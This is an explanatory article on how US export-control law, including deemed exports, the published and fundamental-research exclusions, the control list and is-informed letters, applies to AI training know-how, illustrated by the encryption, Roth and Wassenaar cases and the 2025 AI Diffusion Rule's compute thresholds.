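# Export controls and deemed-export rules applied to AI training know-how

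## What export law counts as exporting knowledge

Export controls are laws that require people to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or information to another country. States wrote the early ones mostly for weapons and later extended them to dual-use items, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. Artificial intelligence (AI) is dual-use, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train large AI models. A control on the knowledge of how to train a model is harder to picture than one on chips, because an engineer can pass that knowledge to a colleague over lunch without anything visible crossing a border. US law can still treat that conversation as an export, depending on how it defines a few terms.

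### Chips, weights and know-how

A state that wants to slow a rival's AI work can try to hold back chips, model weights or training know-how. Chips are physical goods that can be in only one place at a time, and few companies make the best ones. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Training know-how is the unpublished knowledge of how to produce good weights.

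Training know-how includes data recipes, which specify how much computer code, web text and machine-written exercises to mix together and in what order to feed them to the model. It also includes recipes for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. These recipes cover which tasks to use, how to score them, and which settings keep the process from collapsing halfway. A third example is knowing how to keep one training run going across tens of thousands of chips when some of them fail every day. Some of this knowledge is recorded in documents and code, but much of it is what people remember, including the many things a team tried and dropped.

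Training know-how helps a rival with every later model, whereas stolen weights give it only one model, which soon becomes outdated. However, know-how is of little use to someone without chips.

### What falls under the US rules

*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, outlines the law. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), Congress authorised the President to control exports of technologies and other items, along with certain high-risk activities of US persons. The President does this mainly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In parallel, the State Department licenses weapons and the Treasury administers sanctions, which leaves commercial dual-use products to BIS (Cremean,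 *AI Export Controls*, 2025).

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can require permission for an export only if they cover the item. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item, meaning a commodity, software, or technology, is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, or if it is of US origin and anywhere in the world. Some foreign-made items are also covered, because they contain enough controlled American content or because someone made them directly with certain American technology.

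BIS applies the content test to knowledge as well. When a foreign company mixes controlled US technology into its own, the result generally stays outside the EAR if the US share is 25% or less of the total value, or 10% or less for a few heavily sanctioned countries. The company must file a one-time report before relying on this rule. The calculation requires putting a value on both the US technology and the technology it is mixed with, which for a training method would be close to guesswork.

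If an export is subject to the EAR, BIS has jurisdiction over it, and other parts of the regulations may require a licence. BIS warns against assuming that every export subject to the EAR needs one.

### "Technology", and why "required" narrows it

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. The information can take any form, including blueprints, formulae, spoken words and whatever a visitor can learn by looking. Most of these definitions got their present wording in a June 2016 final rule, in which BIS (2016) brought them closer to the State Department's rules on weapons.

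The information has to concern an item, so a training recipe counts as technology only if a trained model is an item, and there is little doubt that it is. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls model weights "the actual technology item itself". If the weights are an item, information necessary to develop them easily fits the definition of technology.

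A second, more important filter is that, for most entries on its control list, BIS restricts only the technology "required" for the listed product, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C together yield a product that reaches at most 399 MHz, and adding D and E lets a manufacturer reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though the faster product cannot be built without A, B and C. D and E remain "required" even if unlisted products use them too.

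The test suits a product with one decisive number and a few separable steps, but it would suit AI badly. If BIS listed every model above a certain score on some test of dangerous ability, a lab's secret reinforcement-learning recipe would be D. A, B and C would be common knowledge, such as the standard network designs and the usual ways of filtering web text. But a company with ten times as many chips might exceed the same score with A, B and C alone. Computing power and better methods can substitute for each other in training, at least up to a point, and many of the methods can substitute for one another. A lawyer for an AI company would therefore argue early that it is hard to call any one of them peculiarly responsible for the result.

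### Release and deemed export

Technology can leave the country in an email or on a video call to Beijing. It can also pass to a foreign person inside the United States, which BIS covers with the concept of a "release." Under BIS's text, someone releases technology by letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or by exchanging it with a foreign person in speech or writing, including in a chat message or a whiteboard diagram.

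An inspection counts as a release only if it reveals something. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. An engineer who has permission to open a folder of training notes but never opens it has therefore received nothing. The dispute behind the June 2026 order to the AI company Anthropic is whether a user who gets a model's answer over the internet has received anything. BIS separately requires a person who hands over a password, knowing that this will lead to an unauthorised release, to have the same authorisation as for the release itself. Storing or sending unclassified technology under end-to-end encryption to the required standard is not an export, provided nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

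Releasing technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export". The rule does not cover object code, the form a machine runs. This distinction matters for a lab because its training source code also documents many of its methods.

BIS treats a release to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, regardless of birthplace. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives the example of an Indian national who becomes a British citizen and keeps Indian citizenship. The latest citizenship governs, so a release to this person is an export to the United Kingdom. Likewise, a release to a Chinese citizen who later acquired permanent residency in Canada counts as an export to Canada. The rule is easy to administer, but it does not directly measure the risk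 that worries security officials, since the person's relatives and former employers stay where they were.

A matching rule covers offices abroad. If an American lab's London staff explain controlled US technology to a Chinese colleague there, BIS treats this as a deemed reexport from the United Kingdom to China, with some exceptions.

BIS treats an individual as a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a "green card" holder) or a protected person under immigration law, such as a refugee or someone with asylum. Its FAQs list tourists, students, scholars, technical experts, diplomats and sailors as examples of foreign persons. Foreign governments and companies not incorporated or organised to do business in the United States are also foreign persons. A work visa does not change a person's status, so a researcher who spends ten years at an American lab on temporary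 visas remains a foreign person throughout.

BIS has a separate definition of "US person" for its rules on helping restricted foreign projects, and it includes anyone physically in the United States. A researcher on a visa therefore counts as a foreign person when a colleague tells her something, but as a US person when she helps someone abroad.

### Published information and fundamental research

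Large areas of knowledge fall outside the EAR. BIS excludes information that appears in patents, is taught in university catalogue courses, is already published, or comes from fundamental research. The exclusions for published information and fundamental research matter most for AI.

Technology is published when someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it further, whether through a library, an open conference or a website. A paid subscription qualifies if anyone can subscribe. BIS applies the same treatment before publication, when a researcher sends a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, so long as the researcher intends to make it public if they accept it. Most academic work on machine learning is shared in these ways, without a licence.

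The owner of a training recipe can take it out of the EAR by posting it online. BIS still controls some published encryption software and, under an exception it added to the regulations in 2020, files that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to produce the frame of a firearm. The firearm exception shows that BIS can narrow the exclusion for published material by rule when it thinks a file's availability does harm. It has not done so for anything resembling a training method.

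The exclusion for fundamental research dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was gaining a military advantage from American university laboratories, and some wanted to restrict unclassified science. Universities objected, and in 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Dale Corson concluded that openness served American security better than broad secrecy would. On 21 September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under this policy, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use formal classification where national security requires control. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and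 share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development and production.

The present EAR take the same approach. To qualify for the exclusion, results must be of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share, and the researchers must intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. They may still delay publication briefly to protect a patent, or let a sponsor check that the paper does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets. Once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep a result proprietary, however, the result becomes subject to the EAR. The exclusion also covers only the results of the research, so if a company lends its secret recipe to a university group for an open project, the recipe stays under BIS's jurisdiction.

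Whether researchers are free to publish settles most cases for a commercial AI lab. Its researchers may do science as basic as any at a university, but they usually cannot publish a training method without the company's consent, which the company has strong commercial reasons to refuse. Researchers who need that consent are not free to publish in BIS's sense. NSDD-189 protects professors and open-source groups, but it was never meant to protect trade secrets, which now include the most valuable training know-how.

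### The control list, EAR99, licences and letters

Once jurisdiction is established, the next step is to check the Commerce Control List. BIS divides the list into ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, and each category into five product groups, lettered A to E. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In ECCN 3E001, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology. A company normally classifies its own products, but it can ask BIS for a ruling in doubtful cases.

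An item that is subject to the EAR but fits no entry is classed as EAR99. Most ordinary consumer goods and business information are EAR99, and exporters can generally send EAR99 items abroad without a licence. Cremean points out that these items are still subject to end-user and end-use controls, which let BIS require a licence because of who will receive an item or what they will do with it. BIS maintains an Entity List of foreign organisations for this purpose, and has separate rules for uses such as missiles and military intelligence.

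A licence is BIS's written permission for a particular export or other regulated activity. The regulations contain licence exceptions, which allow an export that would otherwise need a licence to go ahead without one if it meets stated conditions.

BIS can also act faster by using Part 744 of the EAR to inform one company, confidentially and in writing, that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. It does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter, and the Harvard Law Review essay describes how it works. In a parallel provision for foreign-made items, BIS limits the power to two named senior officials and people acting at their direction, who may give the notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. The requirement binds only the company that received the notice, so a competitor with an identical product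 may continue as before until it gets its own letter.

Such a letter is probably the quickest way to control training know-how, because the know-how does not need to be on the control list. It must still be subject to the EAR, so a letter cannot cover a recipe that its owner has already published. BIS must also connect its demand to one of the end uses or end users in the regulations.

BIS can also list a technology temporarily, under ECCN 0E521, while it decides on a permanent classification. In January 2020, it used the equivalent entry for software to control a narrow class of programs for training neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar geographic data. Congress made permanent additions harder to justify. Under ECRA, Cremean explains, regulators who want to control an emerging technology must weigh how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect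 its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad.

### No entry covers training methods as such

As of early December 2026, the control list has no entry for methods of training AI models. The closest was ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of certain advanced models until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the removal. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule that had created the entry, and its new controls concern chips and the data centres that rent them out. Cremean's survey of the earlier rules also found that most AI controls were on hardware, with a few narrow ones on software.

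An unpublished training recipe is therefore, in the normal case, EAR99 technology. BIS has jurisdiction over it and requires no licence for it.

Know-how about running large clusters comes close to a listed entry because the machines in them are on the list. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule on data centres covers the listed chips and associated software and technology, and older entries cover technology for the "use" of certain listed computers. But BIS has long read "use" in such entries to mean all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, so these entries usually don't cover advice on operation alone, such as how to restart a training run after a hardware fault.

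The other is work for a listed military product. In BIS's example, any technology peculiar to making aircraft specially designed for military use counts as "required", however minor. A training method developed solely for such an aircraft could therefore be controlled through the aircraft's entry, but a method for general-purpose models could not.

### A recipe explained at a whiteboard

For example, a Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa is a researcher at an AI lab in San Francisco. A colleague uses a whiteboard to explain the lab's unpublished recipe for reinforcement learning to her, including the tasks, scoring and settings. The tests then apply in this order.

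1. The recipe is information necessary to develop a model, and the model is an item. The recipe is technology.
2. The lab holds it in the United States, so it is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies.
3. The lab has not published the recipe and does not mean to. It did the research for its own commercial use. Neither exclusion applies.
4. The colleague has explained the recipe aloud and in writing, which makes a release.
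5. She has neither US citizenship, a green card nor protected status. She is a foreign person.
6. China is her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The lab has just exported technology to China.
7. No entry on the control list describes the recipe. It is EAR99.
8. BIS has sent the lab no letter about it, and the lab has no reason to think that the recipe will reach a restricted organisation or serve a restricted use. The lab needs no licence.

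The conversation is legally an export to China, and the lab may hold it without telling anyone. The answer depends on the last two steps, which are also the ones BIS can change most quickly. A new list entry would change the answer for every lab in the country, and BIS could change it for this lab by tomorrow with a letter.

Suppose the lab had posted the recipe on its website the week before. The analysis would stop at step 3 because the recipe would no longer be subject to the EAR, and the colleague could explain it to anyone, in San Francisco or Shanghai. The exclusion covers only what the lab posted, though. If the researcher asks why the lab chose a particular setting and the colleague describes four failed attempts that aren't in the paper, that information is unpublished and the analysis starts again at step 1.

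Suppose instead that the recipe is still secret but the researcher has received her green card. The inquiry now stops at step 5, because a transfer of technology between two people in the United States is not an export if the recipient is not a foreign person. The same explanation given the day before the date on her card would have been an export to China. If she later flies to Beijing and explains the recipe there, she exports it in the ordinary sense, and the rules on destinations and end users apply to her despite her green card.

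The answer changes more sharply if the colleague shares a chip design instead of the recipe. Suppose he sketches the unpublished circuit design of a processor the lab is developing, and she is still on her visa. Technology for developing advanced processors is on the list. ECCN 3E002, for instance, covers technology for processors with certain powerful arithmetic units, and BIS controls it for national security reasons. If the design falls within that entry, the lab needs a licence before it shows the design to a Chinese citizen. A Canadian colleague could in most cases see the same sketch without one. The newer restrictions on AI chips do not automatically add to this. BIS introduced them in October 2022 and revised them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and both versions left deemed exports out of the special licence requirement for those chips. In a case like this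 one, the lab therefore had to apply because of the older national security entry.

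## Earlier attempts to control knowledge: encryption code, plasma research and intrusion software

Explaining AI training methods to a foreign colleague requires no licence because BIS has never put those methods on its control list. It could still do so, and the US government has tried to restrict knowledge before. In the 1990s it required licences for posting encryption programs online. In 2008 it won the conviction of a professor who had shared military research with foreign graduate students. After 2013 it spent eight years deciding how to control knowledge about breaking into computers. All three bear on whether a control on training know-how would survive in court and work in practice.

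### Encryption source code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government intercepts foreign communications, and officials feared that good encryption would make these unreadable, so they required a license to export it, as they did for weapons. But an encryption method is also a piece of mathematics, and the rules applied to academics who wanted to publish one.

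Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption system called Snuffle, partly to show that the export rules were absurd. The government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, widely available formulas that turn an input into a short, hard-to-reverse value. Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption system, and its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. Bernstein also wrote an academic paper about it and instructions that restated the code in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of these, and dropped that requirement for the paper only after he sued.

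In December 1996, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and the case became a dispute about the EAR. The department did not extend its usual exclusion for published material to encryption software. Posting a program on a website that foreigners could reach was an export that required a licence, while printing the same program in a book generally did not require one.

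Bernstein won by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the majority reasoned that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers source code because cryptographers use it to explain their methods to each other, much as economists use graphs. The government objected that source code also controls machines, but the majority did not accept that a text loses its protection because it is useful.

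Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline did not apply if they referred the application to the President, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The judges held that this licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking without an official's permission. They also cited evidence that some cryptographers were censoring themselves, and that software vendors kept quiet about the system's faults because they depended on the officials who ran it.

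The majority called its holding narrow and did not decide whether object code is speech. It noted that the government had not tried to show that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, a showing that might have justified a restraint. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson argued that most people who receive encryption code want it to keep their messages secret and hardly any want to discuss it, so he saw exporting it as conduct that only occasionally involves speech.

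According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court agreed to the government's request for a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion in Bernstein's favor. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption so that people could post such code after doing little more than notifying officials. The court sent the case back in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but his suit ended in 2003.

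Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had meanwhile asked to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but that the electronic version would need one if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that what the code does affects only how far the government may regulate it. The court said that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it directly. It did not apply this test to encryption, and sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider under the relaxed rules.

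The Supreme Court did not rule on either case. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that the debates after the encryption suits settled that governments can control intangible code. That fairly describes what BIS does, but the courts settled much less, since one withdrew its opinion and the other sent its case back to the lower court undecided.

The question has since returned in a challenge by Defense Distributed, a company that publishes files for 3D-printing firearms, to a New Jersey law against giving such files to people who are not licensed gun makers. The Third Circuit ruled in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that code can be speech, but that purely functional code with no expressive use is not. The company lost because it had not presented enough facts to show its files were expressive, as Bloomberg Law's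 *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explains. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code as such, or only code with some further sign of expression.

For AI, the question of First Amendment protection matters most for model weights, which are billions of numbers that no human reads. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections even so. Hale reported in *'Way out of line'* (2026) that the government's limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models have already led to a lawsuit.

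Training know-how has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than model weights, because a researcher who explains a recipe to a colleague is speaking. The Ninth Circuit said that Bernstein's English instructions were, if anything, "nearer the heartland of the First Amendment" than his code. On that reasoning, requiring a licence to explain a recipe at a whiteboard would burden speech more plainly than the encryption rules did.

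Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their encryption code, whereas an AI lab wants to keep its training methods secret. The encryption rules looked like censorship because they restricted publication. A licence rule that applied only to unpublished training methods would restrict private exchanges but not publication.

Courts have accepted restrictions of this kind for weapons. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, which had earlier sided with Bernstein, upheld the conviction of Chi Mak for trying to export a defence article to China. It rejected his First Amendment defence because the arms-export law was substantially related to an important government interest. The trial judge had also required prosecutors to prove that the documents were not in the public domain. BIS could therefore probably defend a licence requirement for secret training methods, especially one with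 clear criteria, but it would have much more trouble defending a ban on publishing them. An is-informed letter falls somewhere in between. It leaves publication free, but a judge who shared the *Bernstein* majority's worries might ask what limits the discretion of the official who signs it.

Anyone with an ordinary computer could run an encryption program posted online, so a single leak defeated the export control. A leaked training recipe would do less damage because using it requires AI chips.

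### Professor Roth and the drone data

John Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, the electrically charged gas in lightning and neon signs. In 2004 the US Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company in Knoxville, to develop plasma devices that could help steer military drones. Roth owned a minority stake in the company, which one of his former students helped run, and he joined the project as a consultant.

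According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (2011), Roth proposed to put two of his graduate students on the work, an American and a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai. The company objected to Dai, so the American was to handle the restricted data at the company's offices while Dai worked at the university without access to it. This separation broke down, and Dai gained access to the project's weekly reports. Dai also used the Force Stand, a device the team had developed to test the plasma equipment, and an Iranian student had access to it several times.

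In May 2006, Roth flew to China to lecture. He took a printed weekly report, a flash drive with more reports, and a laptop that held a proposal for a separate project at the Defense Department's advanced research agency. He also had Dai send him a paper with project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 of conspiracy, fifteen illegal exports and wire fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*, the wire fraud was defrauding the university of his honest services. Courthouse News described the conviction as reportedly the first of its kind. The judge sentenced Roth, then 72, to four years in prison, followed by two years of supervised release.

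Prosecutors brought the case under the Arms Export Control Act and the State Department's arms rules, not the EAR. The arms rules required a licence before any foreign national could see technical data for a weapon on the US Munitions List, and the Act barred judges from reviewing the government's decision to list an item. A lab with an EAR99 training recipe faces very different rules.

To convict Roth, the government had to prove that he knew he was breaking the law. The jury had plenty to go on:

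- Roth had signed a subcontract acknowledging that export controls applied to the second phase of the work, and his contract barred foreign nationals from it.
- The university's export control officer had told him by phone and email that the data was controlled, and had warned him not to take any of it to China.
- His former student at the company had made him agree to the same thing.
- All but one page of the proposal on his laptop carried an export-control marking.
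- The American student testified that the main reason for keeping the two students' work apart was Dai's citizenship and the controlled data.

Roth had told the export control officer that his research was in the public domain. The restrictions he had accepted would have made it hard to claim the exclusion for fundamental research.

On appeal, he argued that the data was not military because the team planned to test its devices on a civilian aircraft first. The Sixth Circuit held that the controls apply at every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone. He also argued that he could be convicted only if he knew the data was on the Munitions List, but the judges held that knowing his conduct was unlawful was enough. Finally, he challenged his conviction over the proposal, which neither he nor anyone else had opened in China. The court upheld that conviction too, because a jury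 could infer from his dealings with the company that he knew what the file contained.

Roth's sentence shows that sharing technical knowledge with a student in Tennessee can lead to prison, even when no spy or foreign buyer is involved. But outside work on listed weapons, an AI researcher would usually not need a licence to share know-how unless BIS added a list entry or sent the lab a letter. If the lab told its staff about such a letter, prosecutors would have evidence that they knew about the requirement.

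Prosecutors would still have to prove what the researcher passed on. The charges against Roth, as the court describes them, concerned reports, a proposal, a paper and a piece of equipment, not his lectures in China or the expertise he had built up over a career. An AI lab's code, documents and chat logs might provide similar evidence. But an engineer who tells a friend over dinner, from memory, that a certain setting makes training collapse leaves no evidence comparable to the flash drive in Roth's case.

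### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Both disputes arose under American law alone. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on which weapons and dual-use items to control. It had 41 members in 2013, including the United States, Russia and almost all European Union states, and India joined in 2017. Members change the lists only by consensus. The group cannot bind its members, so each has to put the changes into its own law.

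In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add intrusion software to its control list. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the idea to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. The drafters meant to control commercial spyware such as FinFisher, according to Just Security, but their wording did not clearly distinguish it from ordinary security tools.

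The drafters defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. To meet the definition, it also had to either extract or alter data, or change the normal course of a program so that it would carry out instructions from outside. The drafters controlled the systems for producing, delivering and operating this software, as well as the technology, meaning the know-how, for developing it. They did not control the software itself, apparently so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious programs.

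Security researchers objected that the definition described a technique that well-meaning programmers use constantly. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, gave the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts programs and changes how they run. Programmers use it to fix security holes and find bugs, yet it fitted the definition. The researchers also argued that leaving malware samples uncontrolled would not protect research, because the list covered the recipes and automated tools that find weaknesses and generate attacks. Researchers need to exchange these to learn which weaknesses to fix first.

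The United States had not yet adopted the controls in May 2015, when BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions. The proposal counted proprietary research on computer vulnerabilities as controlled technology, and BIS asked companies how many deemed-export licences they would need.

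Martin and Willis (2015) estimated that Google would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Because Google's engineers worked in many countries, the rule could apply to their emails, code reviews, bug reports, instant messages and even some in-person conversations. Martin and Willis wanted Google to be free to share such information with its own engineers in any country. RCE Security, a security blog, described a student who could not publish his full dissertation because he was unsure what the Wassenaar definitions covered.

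BIS received almost 300 comments and dropped the proposal. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion-software controls removed from the list. The other members did not agree. Abdollah reported in *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools* (2016) that American negotiators failed to get most of the narrower language they wanted at the December meeting in Vienna.

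In December 2017, the members narrowed the software entry to programs for the "command and control" of intrusion software. They exempted ordinary updates, as well as technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the US delegation, explained why the second exemption was needed in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, an article for The Hill. Under the old text, she wrote, defenders facing a fast-spreading attack such as the WannaCry worm could have waited days or weeks for paperwork before sharing their analysis across a border.

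BIS finally adopted the controls in *Information Security Controls* (2021), together with a broad licence exception. The exception generally does not let a company send controlled items to private users in China, except for some favoured customers and defensive uses. But after years of complaints from multinational companies, BIS had largely given up on controlling conversations inside them, and it did not apply the restriction on private users to deemed exports. An American security company can therefore usually explain its methods to a Chinese engineer on its own staff in the United States, provided the engineer isn't acting for a government and the company has no reason to expect misuse.

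Like those companies, AI labs employ people of many nationalities who discuss technical problems all day, so a licence requirement for training methods could produce the same flood of applications. The controlled methods would again be hard to define, since a method that makes a model better at finding software flaws may differ little from one that makes it better at mathematics. Extending the control to other countries through Wassenaar would require the consent of every member, including Russia.

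The comparison with intrusion software is weaker when it comes to who would be affected. Security researchers at rival companies, universities and volunteer projects need to warn each other about flaws, and delay leaves everyone exposed. Leading AI labs already keep their best training methods secret from each other, so a control would mostly disrupt work inside a few large companies. These companies can afford lawyers and could separate some teams by nationality, as Roth's project tried to do with two students. Regulators might find them easier to supervise than a worldwide community of researchers.

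The 2017 compromise would be hard to copy for AI, however. Negotiators could describe and exempt vulnerability reporting because it is a recognisable activity with a defensive purpose. A similar exemption for methods used in AI safety research would let through much of the controlled know-how, because developers use much the same reinforcement-learning methods to make a model refuse dangerous requests as to make it more capable.

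The BIS rule was also slow to take effect. Mohawk Global's *Interim rule for new cybersecurity export controls delayed to March* (2022) reports that BIS delayed its start until 7 March 2022. That was more than eight years after the Wassenaar members had agreed on the original text. A lab's secret training recipe is unlikely to stay valuable for nearly that long.

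## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and its rescission

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved much faster on AI than it had on intrusion software. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of the largest models to its control list without first being proposed for public comment. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Although the rule covered model weights, it controlled almost none of the knowledge behind the models.

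BIS wanted to keep the most advanced models, and the means of making them, out of China and other countries under a US arms embargo, while letting trusted companies elsewhere keep using them. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips or controlled weights to any country, but eased the requirement for 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Applicants from embargoed countries could expect a refusal. Most other countries could receive chips up to a national cap, and companies that accepted BIS's security conditions could get more.

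### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The new list entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations, unless the developer had published them. BIS used training computation as a stand-in for ability because the two tend to rise together and because developers fix a computing budget before training starts. It chose 10²⁶ because companies already stored the weights of models trained with less computation around the world, and foreign developers offered such models too. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

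The licence requirement applied to every destination. Under the regulatory text archived by AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would presume denial for any recipient with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, outside the United States and the 18 partners. A licence exception covered companies from those countries, and they could keep controlled weights in most other parts of the world if the building met certain security standards. An American lab could thus have put its weights in its own secure data centre in Brazil, but an application to export them to a Brazilian company would probably have been denied.

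BIS controlled model weights strictly because they are easy to copy and a single theft might be impossible to reverse. A thief with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than someone using it through a chatbot. BIS placed no new restriction on API access because it lets customers use a model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

### Counting the operations

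The entry came with its own arithmetic. Consider a simple network with N weights. For each training example, the network needs about 2N operations to produce an output, and the training software needs about 4N more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training on D examples therefore takes 6ND operations. For a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as an example. A model with one trillion weights, all of them active on every token, would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

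6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶

The compute count included fine-tuning and all other later training, but not collecting and curating the data. A lab that did this better could therefore have built a stronger model while staying under the threshold.

BIS tried to close a gap created by distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less computation, so counting only the student's training would understate the computation behind it. Under the entry's technical notes, if more than a tenth of the student's training used unpublished data from a single teacher, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the teacher's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to add the operations used to train the teacher.

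Suppose a lab spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on a closed teacher model and 2 × 10²⁵ on a student, with half of the student's training on the teacher's unpublished answers. The student's count is at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, so its weights are controlled, while the teacher's are not. Read literally, the notes would also have controlled the weights of a tiny student of any closed model above 10²⁶ operations, unless another exclusion applied. This was the only case in which the choice of training method changed a model's legal status, and even then BIS controlled the resulting weights, not the method.

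### Open models and the moving threshold

A developer could remove a model from the entry by publishing its weights. The encryption rules of the 1990s, by contrast, had restricted publication. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. For example, small research groups used them to study safety, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on them.

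The exemption made it pointless to guard closed models that were no better than open ones, because a hostile government could download an open model instead. BIS therefore let the threshold rise as open models improved. The entry excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks.

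If the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but the most efficient published methods could produce its equal with 2 × 10²⁶, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁶. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations is not controlled, but one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶ is, even if it performs no better than the open model. Better published methods would ordinarily lower the threshold over time, but BIS specified that it should not fall for that reason, so that companies could rely on it. An exporter could classify its own model using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if they had issued any, or ask BIS for a ruling.

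Many companies train an open model further and keep the result private. BIS exempted these closed models too, as long as the further training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

Suppose that a company starts from the best open model available, which was trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that published methods could not have produced its equal with fewer. The limit on further training is a quarter of that number, 3.75 × 10²⁵, because this is higher than the fixed figure. The company's closed version is still exempt after 3 × 10²⁵ further operations, but after 4 × 10²⁵ the company needs a licence to export the weights. The entry measures the 25 per cent against the best open model, not against all the operations in the finished model, which would put the limit at 5 × 10²⁵.

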